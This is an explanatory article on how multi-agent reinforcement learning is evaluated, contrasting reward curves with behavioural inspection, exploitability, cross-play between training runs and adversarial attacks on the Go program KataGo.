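# Watching policies versus measuring reward as evidence of what multi-agent reinforcement learning has taught

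## What do reward and observed behaviour each measure?

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several decision-making programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Researchers usually judge the result by how much reward the agents collect per episode, which is one complete pass through the task. They can also watch the same episodes to see what the agents do, which the reward total doesn't record.

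### A foraging game

In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024) explain the field through a small game called level-based foraging. Three robots move around a grid with scattered apples. Every robot and apple has a level. Robots next to an apple can collect it if they all try at the same moment and their levels add up to at least the apple's level. A separate agent controls each robot. At every step, the agent observes all or part of the grid and chooses one of six actions: move in one of four directions, try to collect an apple, or do nothing. The episode ends when no apples remain or time runs out.

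An agent's policy is the learned rule that maps its observations to actions, or to probabilities of actions. The policies of all the agents together form the joint policy. An environment instance is one starting situation, with the robots and apples on particular squares. The game can draw a new instance at random for each episode.

The rewards determine whether a game is cooperative, competitive or mixed. If every robot receives +1 whenever any robot picks up an apple, their interests coincide and the game is cooperative. Chess is competitive, since one side's gain is the other side's loss. The foraging game in the textbook's software is mixed. Only the robots that take part in a pick-up receive a reward, in proportion to their levels, so they compete for the low-level apples even though they need each other for the high-level ones. For example, suppose the levels of all the apples add up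 to 6, and a level-1 robot and a level-2 robot together pick up a level-3 apple. The apple is worth 3/6, so the level-1 robot receives 1/6 and the level-2 robot receives 2/6.

### What the return measures

The return is the sum of the rewards that an agent or a team collects in one episode. Since chance affects every episode, researchers report an average over many, which estimates the expected return. For agent *i* under the joint policy π, Albrecht and colleagues define it as

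$$U_i(\pi)=\sum_{H}\Pr(H\mid\pi)\,u_i(H),\qquad u_i(H)=\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,r_i^{t}$$

Here *H* is the full history of an episode, *r* is the reward at step *t*, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less whenever it is below 1. Leaving aside noise in the observations, the probability of a history is

$$\Pr(H\mid\pi)=\mu(s^0)\prod_{t}\pi(a^t\mid h^t)\,T(s^{t+1}\mid s^t,a^t)$$

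The first factor, μ, is the probability of the starting situation. Each step then contributes two factors, the probability that the agents choose the joint action *a* given what they have observed so far, *h*, and the probability *T* that the environment responds as it did.

Measuring reward reduces a joint policy's behaviour to one number per agent, or one number for a team with a shared reward, so many joint policies must have the same value. For example, three robots with six actions each have 216 joint actions at every step. If there are only ten possible situations, and each policy always acts the same way in the same situation, there are still 216¹⁰ joint policies, about 2 × 10²³.

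In the foraging task without discounting, the robots' rewards for clearing the grid always add up to 1, so the total doesn't show who picked up which apple or in what order. Discounting makes the total depend on speed, but on little else. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) trained a single agent in a maze that gives a reward of 1 at the goal and nothing before it. With γ at 0.99, a return between 0.84 and 0.86 corresponds to a path of 15 to 17 steps, so a reader can work out the length of the path from the return, but not the route.

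Trained agents can earn similar rewards while behaving differently. In *Beyond Rewards*, Omidshafiei, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) trained three agents 50 times on a plane with three hills, where each agent earned reward by climbing any hill. Two of the training runs ended with similar returns, but the recorded paths showed that only one agent behaved the same way in both.

The return also leaves out how agents would act in histories their joint policy never produces, because those histories have probability zero. For example, if a robot's partner never stops halfway to an apple, how the robot would respond to such a stop does not affect the return. Ordinary recordings omit these responses too, because they contain only what these particular policies did together.

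A game from the textbook with just two actions shows why this matters. Two agents each choose A or B, and both receive 10 if the choices match and nothing if they differ. "Always A" and "always B" both earn 10. Each is a convention, one of several workable ways to coordinate, which helps only if the partners share it. Each is also an equilibrium, a joint policy from which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. (There is a third equilibrium, in which both agents choose at random with even odds, and it earns 5.)

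The "always A" and "always B" conventions both look perfect in self-play, which means training or testing agents with the partners or opponents they were trained beside. Cross-play means testing agents with partners or opponents from other training runs. In cross-play, an "always A" agent that meets an "always B" agent earns nothing.

*JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for testing agents with unfamiliar teammates, applies the idea on a larger scale. For most of the teammates in its collection, its developers trained an agent to be the best possible partner, then tested every partner with every teammate. Returns were generally higher when a teammate played with the partner trained for it, though some groups of other pairings also had high returns. These returns can show that two teammates need different partners but not what the teammates do differently, and the developers compared recorded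 behaviour separately.

In a competitive game, an agent's return depends on its opponent as well as its own policy. An agent can score steadily against a familiar opponent and still be highly exploitable, meaning that the best possible opponents could gain a great deal against it.

### What a learning curve plots

Most papers present returns as a learning curve, which plots average return against training time. Albrecht and colleagues describe how they made one for a simple single-agent task. They trained from scratch 100 times. For each point on the curve, they took the policy at that stage of each training run, ran it for 100 episodes and averaged the returns. They then averaged the results across the 100 runs, so each point summarises 10,000 episodes. The shaded band around the line shows how much the 100 runs' averages differ.

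*Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 75 papers on cooperative agents. Testing at regular intervals during training had become fairly standard, but many papers did not report the interval or the number of test episodes, and a third gave no proper measure of uncertainty.

The policy tested to produce the curve may also differ from the one that was learning. Agents often take random actions during training to explore, but in Albrecht and colleagues' tests they always took the action they rated best. This is harmless in a maze, but in rock-paper-scissors, where good play requires unpredictability, it would remove the behaviour being tested. Anyone who reports behaviour should therefore say which rule chose the actions.

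Policies can keep changing after the return curve has flattened. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) measured the distances between different agents' policies in a set of small navigation tasks, and these distances kept changing after the return had levelled off. A statement about behaviour therefore has to name a checkpoint, meaning the policies saved at one moment of training and frozen for testing.

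### What behavioural inspection measures

Behavioural inspection means judging a policy by what it does in recorded episodes. Researchers can watch the episodes, count events or sort the behaviour automatically. Omidshafiei and colleagues cite a hide-and-seek experiment in which researchers inspected recordings and found agents exploiting flaws in the simulated physics. Researchers can also simply list a sample of actions. In *Addressing Rotational Learning Dynamics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sidahmed and Chavdarova (2024) show the sampled moves of rock-paper-scissors players beside the reward curves. Some players kept repeating a few of the moves even though their reward had settled.

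Omidshafiei and colleagues automated the sorting with a program that learns to place recorded episodes on a map, with similar behaviour close together. It does this for the behaviour of the whole group and of each agent, without using rewards or needing access to the policies. A person still has to interpret the resulting clusters.

Counting specific behaviours falls between measuring reward and watching policies. *Coordination Matters* (Cardei, Landers and Doryab, 2026) compared training methods on level-based foraging with two robots. Two of the methods, MAPPO and IQL, reached nearly equal average returns of 0.984 and 0.994, but the IQL robots made 65% fewer failed attempts to pick something up and collected food at a 16% higher rate.

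Formally, a count like this is the same kind of quantity as the return. It is an average over the same histories, with a different function in place of *u*:

$$D(\pi)=\sum_{H}\Pr(H\mid\pi)\,d(H)$$

where *d* might be the number of failed pick-ups in the episode. So a behavioural measure is exposed to chance exactly as a score is, and it needs an equally careful sample. A vivid recording is one draw of *H*.

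The main difference is who chooses the function. The designer of the task fixes the reward before training starts, and everyone who uses the task shares it. The researcher picks *d*, often after seeing some results, and Cardei and colleagues acknowledge that their own approach depends on such judgement. They also report a case where a reasonable count is misleading. In a simulated warehouse with four robots, MAPPO had a rate of cancelled movements of 0.0016, against 0.0227 for another method, IPPO, which suggests much smoother traffic. But the MAPPO robots made 0.12 deliveries per episode, against 2.7 for the IPPO robots, and robots that do little work seldom get in each other's way. The count has to be read alongside a measure of outcome here, just as the foraging scores had to be read alongside a count of behaviour.

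Researchers have to create the situations that ordinary episodes leave out. An intervention test changes one thing, such as a partner, a message or a layout, to see whether the behaviour changes. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), a collection of environments for agents whose interests partly conflict, includes such a test. The test exposes a policy to different levels of cooperation from others, and to departures from cooperation over time, and records the policy's response instead of the return.

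### Three sources of chance

The formula for the return shows two sources of luck. One is μ, the draw of the environment instance, which may place the apples close together or in opposite corners. The other is randomness within an episode, which comes from the agents' action probabilities and the environment's responses, so two episodes with the same start can end differently.

The remaining source does not appear in the formula, because the formula takes π as given. A training run is one complete training from scratch, and its seed is the number that fixes its random choices. Patterson and colleagues trace the differences between runs to the agent's random starting values and the experience it happens to meet, which they liken to nature and nurture. When they repeated their maze training 30 times with the same algorithm, the best and worst agents differed widely. When several agents learn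 at once, each one's experience also depends on what the others have learned so far, and Sidahmed and Chavdarova describe the sensitivity to seeds as worse than with one agent.

*Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) gives separate measures for variation between training runs and variation between repeated episodes of one fixed policy. It also measures swings over time within a single run, and these swings are a reason to be wary when someone reports only the best checkpoint.

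Results from repeated episodes can still combine chance in which layout is drawn with chance within the episode. Suppose a checkpoint clears the grid in 80 of 100 episodes, each on a new layout. It might always succeed on four-fifths of layouts and always fail on the rest, or it might have an 80% chance on every layout. Both are consistent with the total, but running each layout ten times would distinguish them. In the first case, every layout would give ten successes or none. In the second, only about 11% of layouts would give ten successes, and almost none would give zero. Only in the first case is there a type of layout that an engineer could identify as the source of the failures and work on.

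### Three claims and the samples they need

The statement that foraging robots wait for each other beside an apple can mean that they waited in the recorded episodes. A complete recording is enough to show this, without any statistics. One clear case also proves that the checkpoint is capable of waiting, but not how often it waits.

The claim can mean that this checkpoint tends to wait. Showing this requires many episodes with frozen policies and named partners, on instances drawn from the whole range the claim covers. Sidahmed and Chavdarova, for example, tested their policies in 100 environments per seed. If the robots only met the partners they trained with, the finding applies to their joint policy and may not hold for one of them with other partners.

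Or it can mean that the training method tends to produce robots that wait, in which case the sample has to consist of training runs. Patterson and colleagues compare an agent to a single rat in a maze and an algorithm to the rat's subspecies. Sending one rat through the maze a thousand times teaches us a lot about that rat but little about its subspecies. The same problem exists outside reinforcement learning. For *The MultiBERTs* (2021), researchers retrained the language model BERT with many different seeds because it is hard to draw conclusions about a training procedure from the behaviour of a single trained model.

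Which claim matters depends on what the reader has to decide. A warehouse operator about to install one set of policies needs to know about that checkpoint and has little interest in the other runs. Someone choosing a training method needs to know about those runs too. Patterson and colleagues make a related distinction between demonstrations, which show that something is possible, and scientific studies, which are meant to establish an algorithm's properties. They value both but object to confusing them.

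Training runs take a lot of compute, and Gorsane and colleagues found that most papers use few of them and that there is no agreed number. Cardei and colleagues used five, and Sidahmed and Chavdarova used between five and ten. A paper might well print a curve averaged over five runs next to a video from one of them. The curve is evidence about the method, but from only five runs. The video shows one episode from one checkpoint, so a reader who takes it as showing what the method teaches is ignoring the other layouts and the other four runs.

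## Why can steady reward hide a weak policy in a competitive game?

Two agents trained against each other in a competitive game can both play badly and still come out even, so their reward curves can look like those of two excellent players. Rock-paper-scissors is an example small enough to work through by hand.

### Rock-paper-scissors

In rock-paper-scissors, the winner of a round receives +1, the loser receives −1, and a tie gives both players 0. In the game's only equilibrium, each player chooses each move with probability 1/3. Two such players earn 0 on average. Two players who always choose rock tie every round, so they also earn 0, but an opponent who plays paper would beat either of them every time.

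When two copies of any policy play each other in this game, their average return is 0, because the rules are the same for both players and one player's win is the other's loss. So their average return doesn't show how good the policy is.

Exploitability measures the weakness that the return leaves out. The calculation keeps one player's policy fixed, lets the other switch to the best possible reply, and records the gain. It then does the same with the roles reversed. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, call the summed gain NashConv and define exploitability as that sum divided by the number of players. For a two-player zero-sum game, the sum is

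$$\text{NashConv}(\pi)=\sum_{i}\Big[\max_{\pi_i'}U_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})-U_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})\Big]$$

where π with the subscript −*i* is the policy of the other player. The sum is zero at an equilibrium and positive everywhere else.

Suppose a player chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities *r*, *p* and *s*. Against this player, rock earns *s* − *p* on average, paper earns *r* − *s*, and scissors earns *p* − *r*. If the player mixes rock and paper equally, for example, paper wins half the rounds and ties the rest, so it earns 1/2.

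| Policy of both players | Reward against each other | Best reply earns | Summed gain per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 0 | 1 (paper) | 2 |
| Rock or paper, equally often | 0 | 1/2 (paper) | 1 |
| All three, equally often | 0 | 0 (any move) | 0 |

The rewards for the three replies always add up to 0, so the largest can't be negative. It is 0 only if all three are 0, which requires *r* = *p* = *s*. Uniform random play is therefore the only policy that no reply can beat on average.

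Counting moves can also mislead. A player who repeats rock, paper, scissors in a fixed order uses each move a third of the time, but an opponent who notices the pattern wins every round. To detect this weakness, an evaluator would have to check whether earlier moves predict the next one.

### A settled reward and a repeated move

Sidahmed and Chavdarova found this problem in trained agents. They trained pairs of players for 60,000 episodes of 25 rounds, and each player could see its opponent's previous move. Their baseline was MADDPG, which gives each agent its own policy network and, during training, a second network that estimates how good the agents' joint actions are.

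They compared it with a variant called lookahead, which regularly moves the networks part of the way back towards saved earlier versions. This is meant to stop the players from learning in circles. If one player leans towards rock, the other learns to prefer paper, which makes scissors attractive to the first player, and so on. Averaging with earlier versions dampens these cycles.

The players described earlier, who kept repeating moves after their reward had settled, were a baseline pair. They tied because their moves matched. The lookahead players' reward had not fully settled, but they used all three moves, much as the equilibrium requires.

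The sampled moves are only an illustration, but Sidahmed and Chavdarova also measured how far the learned probabilities were from the equilibrium, averaged over ten training runs. The baseline policies eventually moved away from the equilibrium, while the lookahead policies ended close to it. This distance can be measured because the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors is easy to calculate. Sidahmed and Chavdarova also tried using the size of the learning updates as a sign of convergence, which doesn't require a known equilibrium, but found it of little use.

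Rewards should fluctuate somewhat when the players are good. Between two uniform random players, the total reward over 25 rounds has a standard deviation of about 4.1, and an average over 100 episodes still varies by about 0.4. Two players who always choose rock get a flat line at 0, so a very smooth reward curve in this game is a reason to look at the moves.

### Swapping the opponents

When no one knows the equilibrium, researchers can still test agents trained by one method against opponents trained by another. Sidahmed and Chavdarova did this with MATD3, a refinement of MADDPG, in a game between "adversaries" and "good agents". They trained each method with five seeds and tested the resulting policies in 100 environments. The table gives the adversaries' average reward and its standard deviation.

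| Adversaries' training | Against good agents trained the standard way | Against good agents trained with lookahead |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.99 ± 1.73 | 2.14 ± 0.91 |
| Lookahead | 7.41 ± 1.75 | 5.44 ± 1.27 |

Testing each method only against itself would have given two adversary rewards, 2.99 and 5.44. The higher reward could mean that lookahead produces better adversaries or that it produces worse good agents. Swapping opponents between the methods distinguishes these explanations. Lookahead adversaries earn more against both kinds of good agent, and lookahead good agents hold both kinds of adversary to a lower reward. The evidence that lookahead improves good agents is weaker, because one of the two differences is only 0.85 and the results vary a lot between seeds.

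It is not entirely clear which game this was. The table's caption names Physical Deception, in which an adversary must find the target among several landmarks, but the main text discusses the same results under Predator-Prey, in which adversaries chase a faster agent. The text is probably right, because Sidahmed and Chavdarova write that an adversary's reward in Physical Deception depends only on its own policy, and in these results the reward changed with the opponent.

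### Two players who got worse together

Two agents can also lose skill during training without their results against each other showing it. Singh (2026), in *Territory Paint Wars*, describes such a case in a game on a 10 × 10 grid. Two agents paint the tiles they stand on and can lock a tile so that the opponent can't take it back. Whoever holds more tiles after 250 steps wins.

Singh trained the agents with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. After 84,000 episodes, the first version won only 26.8% of its games against an opponent that moved at random. Singh traced this to five implementation mistakes, two of which involved the reward. The program gave the bonus for locked tiles again at every step, so returns grew as large as 10,000. It also determined the winner by comparing these inflated totals.

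With the mistakes corrected, an agent won 73.5% of its games against the random opponent after 8,000 episodes, but only 21.6% after 12,000. Its win rate against its training partner stayed near 50% throughout. According to Singh, each agent had specialised in countering the other and lost the ability to play against anyone else. A win rate of 50% means only that two players are evenly matched. When Singh had two random players compete for 1,000 episodes, each also won about half.

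As a remedy, Singh replaced the training partner with the random opponent in 20% of episodes. Over ten training runs, the agents then won an average of 77.1% of games against that opponent, with a standard deviation of 12.6 points. They won 55.7% in the worst run and 93.9% in the best.

This is good evidence that the agents no longer collapse against a random player, but weaker evidence that they play well in general, because they had now trained against the random opponent used in the test. An opponent they had not trained against would be a better test.

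Singh also removed the corrections one at a time, with one training run for each. Without the method that spreads credit over the steps of an episode, the agent won 9.6% of games against the random opponent. Without rescaled observations, it won 12.6%, even though it had been winning 97% to 100% of recent games against its training partner. Without the final reward for winning, it won 87.1%.

Drops as large as the first two are hard to attribute to chance, but the effect of the final reward is unclear. The 87.1% is above the ten-run average of 77.1% but below the 93.9% that the complete method reached with the same seed, which was its best. The collapse to 21.6% also comes from a single run, so it doesn't show how often training without the remedy ends that way. Singh tested only one game and one algorithm.

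### Choosing more informative opponents

The collapse in Territory Paint Wars showed up in the reward as soon as the opponent changed. Exploitability is also calculated from returns, specifically those of the best possible response to a policy. Reward can therefore be defended as informative when researchers vary the opponents, which they can do in several ways.

The simplest check is to use a fixed set of outside opponents. In *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) used 43 tournament programs, some of them deliberately weak, and scored agents by both average return and exploitability. These scores measure different skills. A uniform random player has zero exploitability but averages 0 against every opponent, including one that always plays rock. To earn more, an agent has to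 detect and use an opponent's habits, which can make its own play predictable. Several learning methods found good counter-strategies to many of the programs but lost to the best ones.

A fixed set of opponents can't reveal a weakness that none of them attacks. Researchers can instead freeze the policy under test, which makes it part of the environment, and use ordinary reinforcement learning to train an opponent to beat it. This opponent's reward is a lower bound on what the best possible opponent would earn, because training may have missed a better strategy.

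Timbers and colleagues checked how close such a bound comes in games small enough for an exact calculation. In Leduc poker, a simplified card game, their trained replies achieved a summed gain of 4.46 against a learned policy, compared with 4.78 for the best possible replies. The policy was slightly more exploitable than random play, which scored 4.74. Its weakness had looked much milder in a direct match, where a strong opponent that plays close to equilibrium won only 0.72 per game, while the best replies would win 2.39 on average.

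The bound can also be loose. In a larger poker game, the trained reply found only 69% of the possible gain against a player who always calls (matches the bet), while an older method with built-in poker knowledge found 99%. Against a random player, the trained reply found 99% and the older method 65%. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that a policy is safe, especially if the researchers tried only one kind of attack.

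Exact calculations, where feasible, can overturn beliefs about which training methods work. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) published exact exploitability calculations for five large games with hidden information in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*. Researchers had developed specialised algorithms for such games because simple self-play seemed to fail. Over more than 7,000 training runs, these algorithms did no better than general-purpose methods in the same family as PPO.

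Even exact exploitability is an incomplete measure of strength. Timbers and colleagues compare two chess programs: a strong program that loses to a single clever line of play, and a program that always resigns. Both are as exploitable as a player can be, although the first is better. The researchers suggest also reporting how much training it takes to find a winning reply.

Another approach is to search for game settings in which multi-agent policies fail, without training an attacker. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method that does this, MADRID, and presents it as faster than learning a best reply and usable with any type of agent.

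Researchers who want to compare whole training methods must also decide how much each opponent should count. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors league has eight players who always choose rock, one who always chooses paper and one who always chooses scissors. If a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, another always-paper player would average 0.7 against them and rank above a uniform random player, who would average 0, because so many of the opponents choose rock.

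Li and Wellman (2024), in *A Meta-Game Evaluation Framework for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, address this by treating the choice of a training method as a move in a larger game, the meta-game. They compared 17 methods, including three simple hand-written strategies, on a negotiation task in which two players divide a pool of goods. Each player values the whole pool at 10. The procedure is as follows:

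1. Prepare ten policies for each method, using different seeds.
2. Estimate the payoffs for every pairing of these policies, with 20,000 simulated games per pairing.
3. Draw ten seeds per method at random, allowing repeats, and average their results into a 17 × 17 table of payoffs.
4. Find an equilibrium of that table, and calculate each method's regret, which is how much less it earns against equilibrium opponents than the best available method would.
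5. Repeat the drawing and the calculations a million times to see how much the results depend on the seeds.

Weighting the opponents in this way changed some of the rankings. In one version of the task, a method that combined independent PPO with search averaged 6.09 against all 17 methods, while another method, R-NaD, averaged 5.98. But against equilibrium opponents, the first method's regret was 0.48, compared with 0.045 for R-NaD. Li and Wellman explain that success against weak opponents can distort a simple average.

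The result still depends on which methods are compared, since a policy may have a weakness that none of the 17 can exploit. A game can also have several equilibria, and the choice between them affects the scores. Li and Wellman therefore prefer the equilibrium that spreads its weight most widely over the methods. They note that distance to equilibrium may be enough for purely adversarial two-player games, because all equilibria in those games are equally good.

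### A superhuman Go program and a weak opponent

Go provides the clearest case of a highly rated policy with a serious weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns by self-play and searches ahead before each move. This search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines.

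Wang and colleagues estimated that KataGo with 512 visits would be rated about 4,500, compared with 3,845 for the best human player. On that scale, the best human should win about 2% of games against it. The estimate assumes that strength is transitive, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C.

Researchers trained an attacker by playing it repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could use KataGo's network to predict replies, but it could affect the game only by making legal moves. The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It did this by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under computer scoring rules. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing in such positions and trained a new attacker.

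The new attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits per move, which would take over an hour on good consumer hardware. Yet human amateurs can beat the attacker, so strength was not transitive.

The researchers could tell from the win rate that KataGo had a weakness, and they learned what it was from the game records. The attacker lets KataGo build a large ring of stones and then captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the method from the records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online, without computer help.

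The rating is still a reasonable guide to results against ordinary opponents. Go players had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited these weaknesses before. But someone who needs a program to withstand deliberate attack can't rely on the rating.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. The original attacker then lost all 50 games against one of the newer networks at 32 visits. But after further training, the attacker won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits. Testing against the original attacker alone would have suggested that the problem was solved.

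In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others. One alternated between training the attacker and the defender for nine rounds, and the other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the original design caused the weakness. They trained new attackers against each program, and attacks on rings of stones still worked against all of them. The 27% result in the table comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research organisation FAR.AI.

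| Program under attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Defender after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

These percentages come from different attackers, so they don't rank the defences. The May 2024 network may have done worse than the December 2023 one because it faced a better attacker. The defences did make attacks harder. A separate attacker trained from an early starting point won 81% of games against the nine-round defender at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096.

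Since changing the type of network didn't remove the weakness, Tseng and colleagues think self-play training is a likely cause. A program that only plays an opponent with its own strength and way of reasoning may rarely explore the positions it misjudges. They suggest that training against a more varied population of opponents, or using methods designed to approach an equilibrium, might reveal such weaknesses during training.

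## Why can equal team reward come from different teamwork?

In a fully cooperative game, the average return is sometimes all that a user needs to know. Suppose a warehouse operator is choosing between two teams of robots. The operator will install a whole team with no further training, use it in the warehouse where it was tested, and judge it only by its average deliveries per shift. If the reward counts deliveries and both teams have the same expected return, the operator has no reason to prefer either, whatever routes the robots take. In *Why Global Performance is a Poor Metric for Verifying Convergence*, Abdallah (2009) acknowledges that global performance is arguably all that matters in the end in a cooperative system, but argues against relying on it.

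Two teams with equal reward are equally good only if the team, the task and the policies stay as they were in the test, and the reward includes everything the operator cares about. For example, one team might make ten deliveries every shift while another alternates between none and twenty. They have the same expected return, but an operator who has promised daily deliveries would not consider them equally good.

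### Conventions and cross-play

When an operator replaces a broken robot with one from another training run, the replacement may have learned a different convention.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a larger version of the matching game described earlier. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers. If they choose the same lever, they score 1 point for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. If they choose different levers, they score nothing. Self-play training settles on one of the nine 1-point levers, and chance determines which.

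Suppose four training runs settle on levers 2, 2, 5 and 8. A cross-play matrix lists the average return for every pairing:

| | Run 1 (lever 2) | Run 2 (lever 2) | Run 3 (lever 5) | Run 4 (lever 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Run 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Run 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Run 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The diagonal contains the self-play returns, which are the ones a learning curve plots. They are all 1, so the runs look equally good. The entries off the diagonal average only 2/12, or about 0.17. In general, if *J* with subscripts *i* and *j* is the expected return when the first agent comes from run *i* and the second from run *j*, the two averages over *S* runs are

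$$\overline{SP}=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{i}J_{ii},\qquad \overline{XP}=\frac{1}{S(S-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}J_{ij}$$

The difference between them is the self-play–cross-play gap.

Hu and colleagues' remedy, other-play, trains each agent with a partner whose version of the game has been relabelled without changing its rules. The nine 1-point levers are interchangeable, so an agent can't count on its partner choosing the same one, but the 0.9-point lever is unique. In their experiment, ordinary self-play agents earned 1 point with their training partners and failed completely with independently trained ones, while other-play agents earned 0.9 with both. Ranking the two methods by self-play return would have favoured ordinary self-play, even though its agents couldn't coordinate with new partners.

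Researchers can also use a cross-play matrix to sort policies into conventions. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) groups policies whose rows are similar, meaning that they succeed and fail with the same partners. In the lever example, runs 1 and 2 have identical rows and form one group. The researcher has to decide how many groups to look for. The returns also don't show what the members of a group have in common, so someone has to look at which levers they pull.

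### Mixed teams in StarCraft

Conventions are harder to spot when agents make hundreds of moves per episode. In *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Wang, Durugkar and colleagues (2024) tested for them in battles from the video game StarCraft II and in a chase in which three predators pursue one prey. They trained teams with five common methods and several seeds, then mixed agents from different teams. For each pair of teams, they tried every split, such as one agent from the first team and four from the second, and averaged the returns.

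Teams whose members had trained together generally scored higher than teams that combined different seeds of the same method. Mixing methods also reduced returns. The table shows results for four of the methods in a battle of five soldiers against six, where the highest possible return is 20.

| | VDN | QMIX | IPPO | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VDN | 17.2 | 12.2 | 9.4 | 8.8 |
| QMIX | 12.2 | 17.9 | 11.8 | 10.6 |
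| IPPO | 9.4 | 11.8 | 16.7 | 11.2 |
| MAPPO | 8.8 | 10.6 | 11.2 | 18.8 |

VDN and QMIX scored nearly the same when all the agents on a team used the same method, at 17.2 and 17.9. But teams that mixed QMIX and IPPO agents scored 11.8, while teams that mixed VDN and IPPO agents scored 9.4. MAPPO scored highest with its own agents but averaged 10.2 with agents from the other three methods, below QMIX at 11.5 and IPPO at 10.8.

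These results show that separately trained teams can be incompatible, but not how common this is. The researchers wanted varied teammates for another experiment, so they chose tasks where the effect was large and ruled out four where it wasn't. The effect varied even among the chosen tasks. In a battle of ten soldiers against eleven, QMIX and MAPPO teams each scored 19.9 by themselves and 18.6 when mixed.

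Differences in skill also affect the matrix. In the chase, teams trained with IQL averaged only 2.0 by themselves but 4.4 when mixed with VDN agents, probably because the VDN agents were better at the task. A low score off the diagonal can come from one weak policy, so it makes sense to check self-play scores before attributing the score to a clash of conventions.

Wang, Durugkar and colleagues also describe a small game in which one member's policy can't be inferred from the team's return. Three agents each choose 0 or 1, and the team wins if exactly one of them chooses 1. Two of the agents choose 1 with probability 1/3. If the third chooses 1, the team wins when both others choose 0, which has probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. If the third chooses 0, the team wins when exactly one of the others chooses 1, which has probability 2 × 1/3 × 2/3, also 4/9.

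But it does once a second copy of the third agent joins the team. If both copies choose 1 with probability *p*, and the remaining agent still does so with probability 1/3, the team wins with probability

$$(1-p)\left(\tfrac{1}{3}+p\right)$$

This is 4/9 when *p* is 1/3 and zero when *p* is 1. Two agents that divide the roles, one always choosing 0 and the other always choosing 1, win 2/3 of the time, which is more than any pair of copies can.

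The researchers confirmed this with two training methods. With one trained agent on the team, the methods earned 33.4 and 33.5 points per episode. With two, they earned 22.5 and 48.9. The method that earned 22.5 had only trained one agent at a time, while the other had trained one or two.

### Low cross-play scores without a clash of conventions

Two agents can follow compatible plans and still fail together because one puts the other in a situation it has never seen. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *OvercookedV2* using Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup in a small kitchen. They trained ten agents by self-play in each kitchen and measured the cross-play scores.

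They then repeated the training with more varied starting points. They recorded games between agents from different runs, saved every tenth moment, and began new training episodes from those moments. The agents still trained only by self-play, so they could not agree on a convention with an agent from another run.

| Kitchen | Standard training: self-play | Standard training: cross-play | Varied starts: self-play | Varied starts: cross-play |
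|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |

In Forced Coordination, the varied starts almost closed the gap. Gessler and colleagues conclude that most of the trouble in Overcooked comes from unfamiliar situations and that the original game is a poor test of coordination. That conclusion fits Coordination Ring less well, because the gap there only narrowed from 118 points to 71, even though cross-play scores doubled.

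Watching how agents fail can help developers identify the cause. Gessler and colleagues played with agents that other researchers had made available online. When a human put plates on several counters, the agents stood in corners or kept picking up and putting down the same onion, even though they had learned every step needed to make more soup. Two agents with clashing conventions would more likely both keep working and get in each other's way. The difference matters to developers because wider training can fix the first problem but may not fix clashing conventions.

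### Does cross-play between seeds predict success with other partners?

A robot's future partners may be made by another company and run different code, so they could differ from it more than two copies of one program trained with different random seeds differ from each other.

Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested whether such differences matter. They wrote 22 versions of other-play training that differed in details such as the type of neural network, its starting values and the learning-rate schedule. Training each version with eight seeds gave 176 policies for the cooperative game Yokai. They discarded 11 versions whose self-play scores were too low, because they could learn little about coordination from pairings with incompetent agents.

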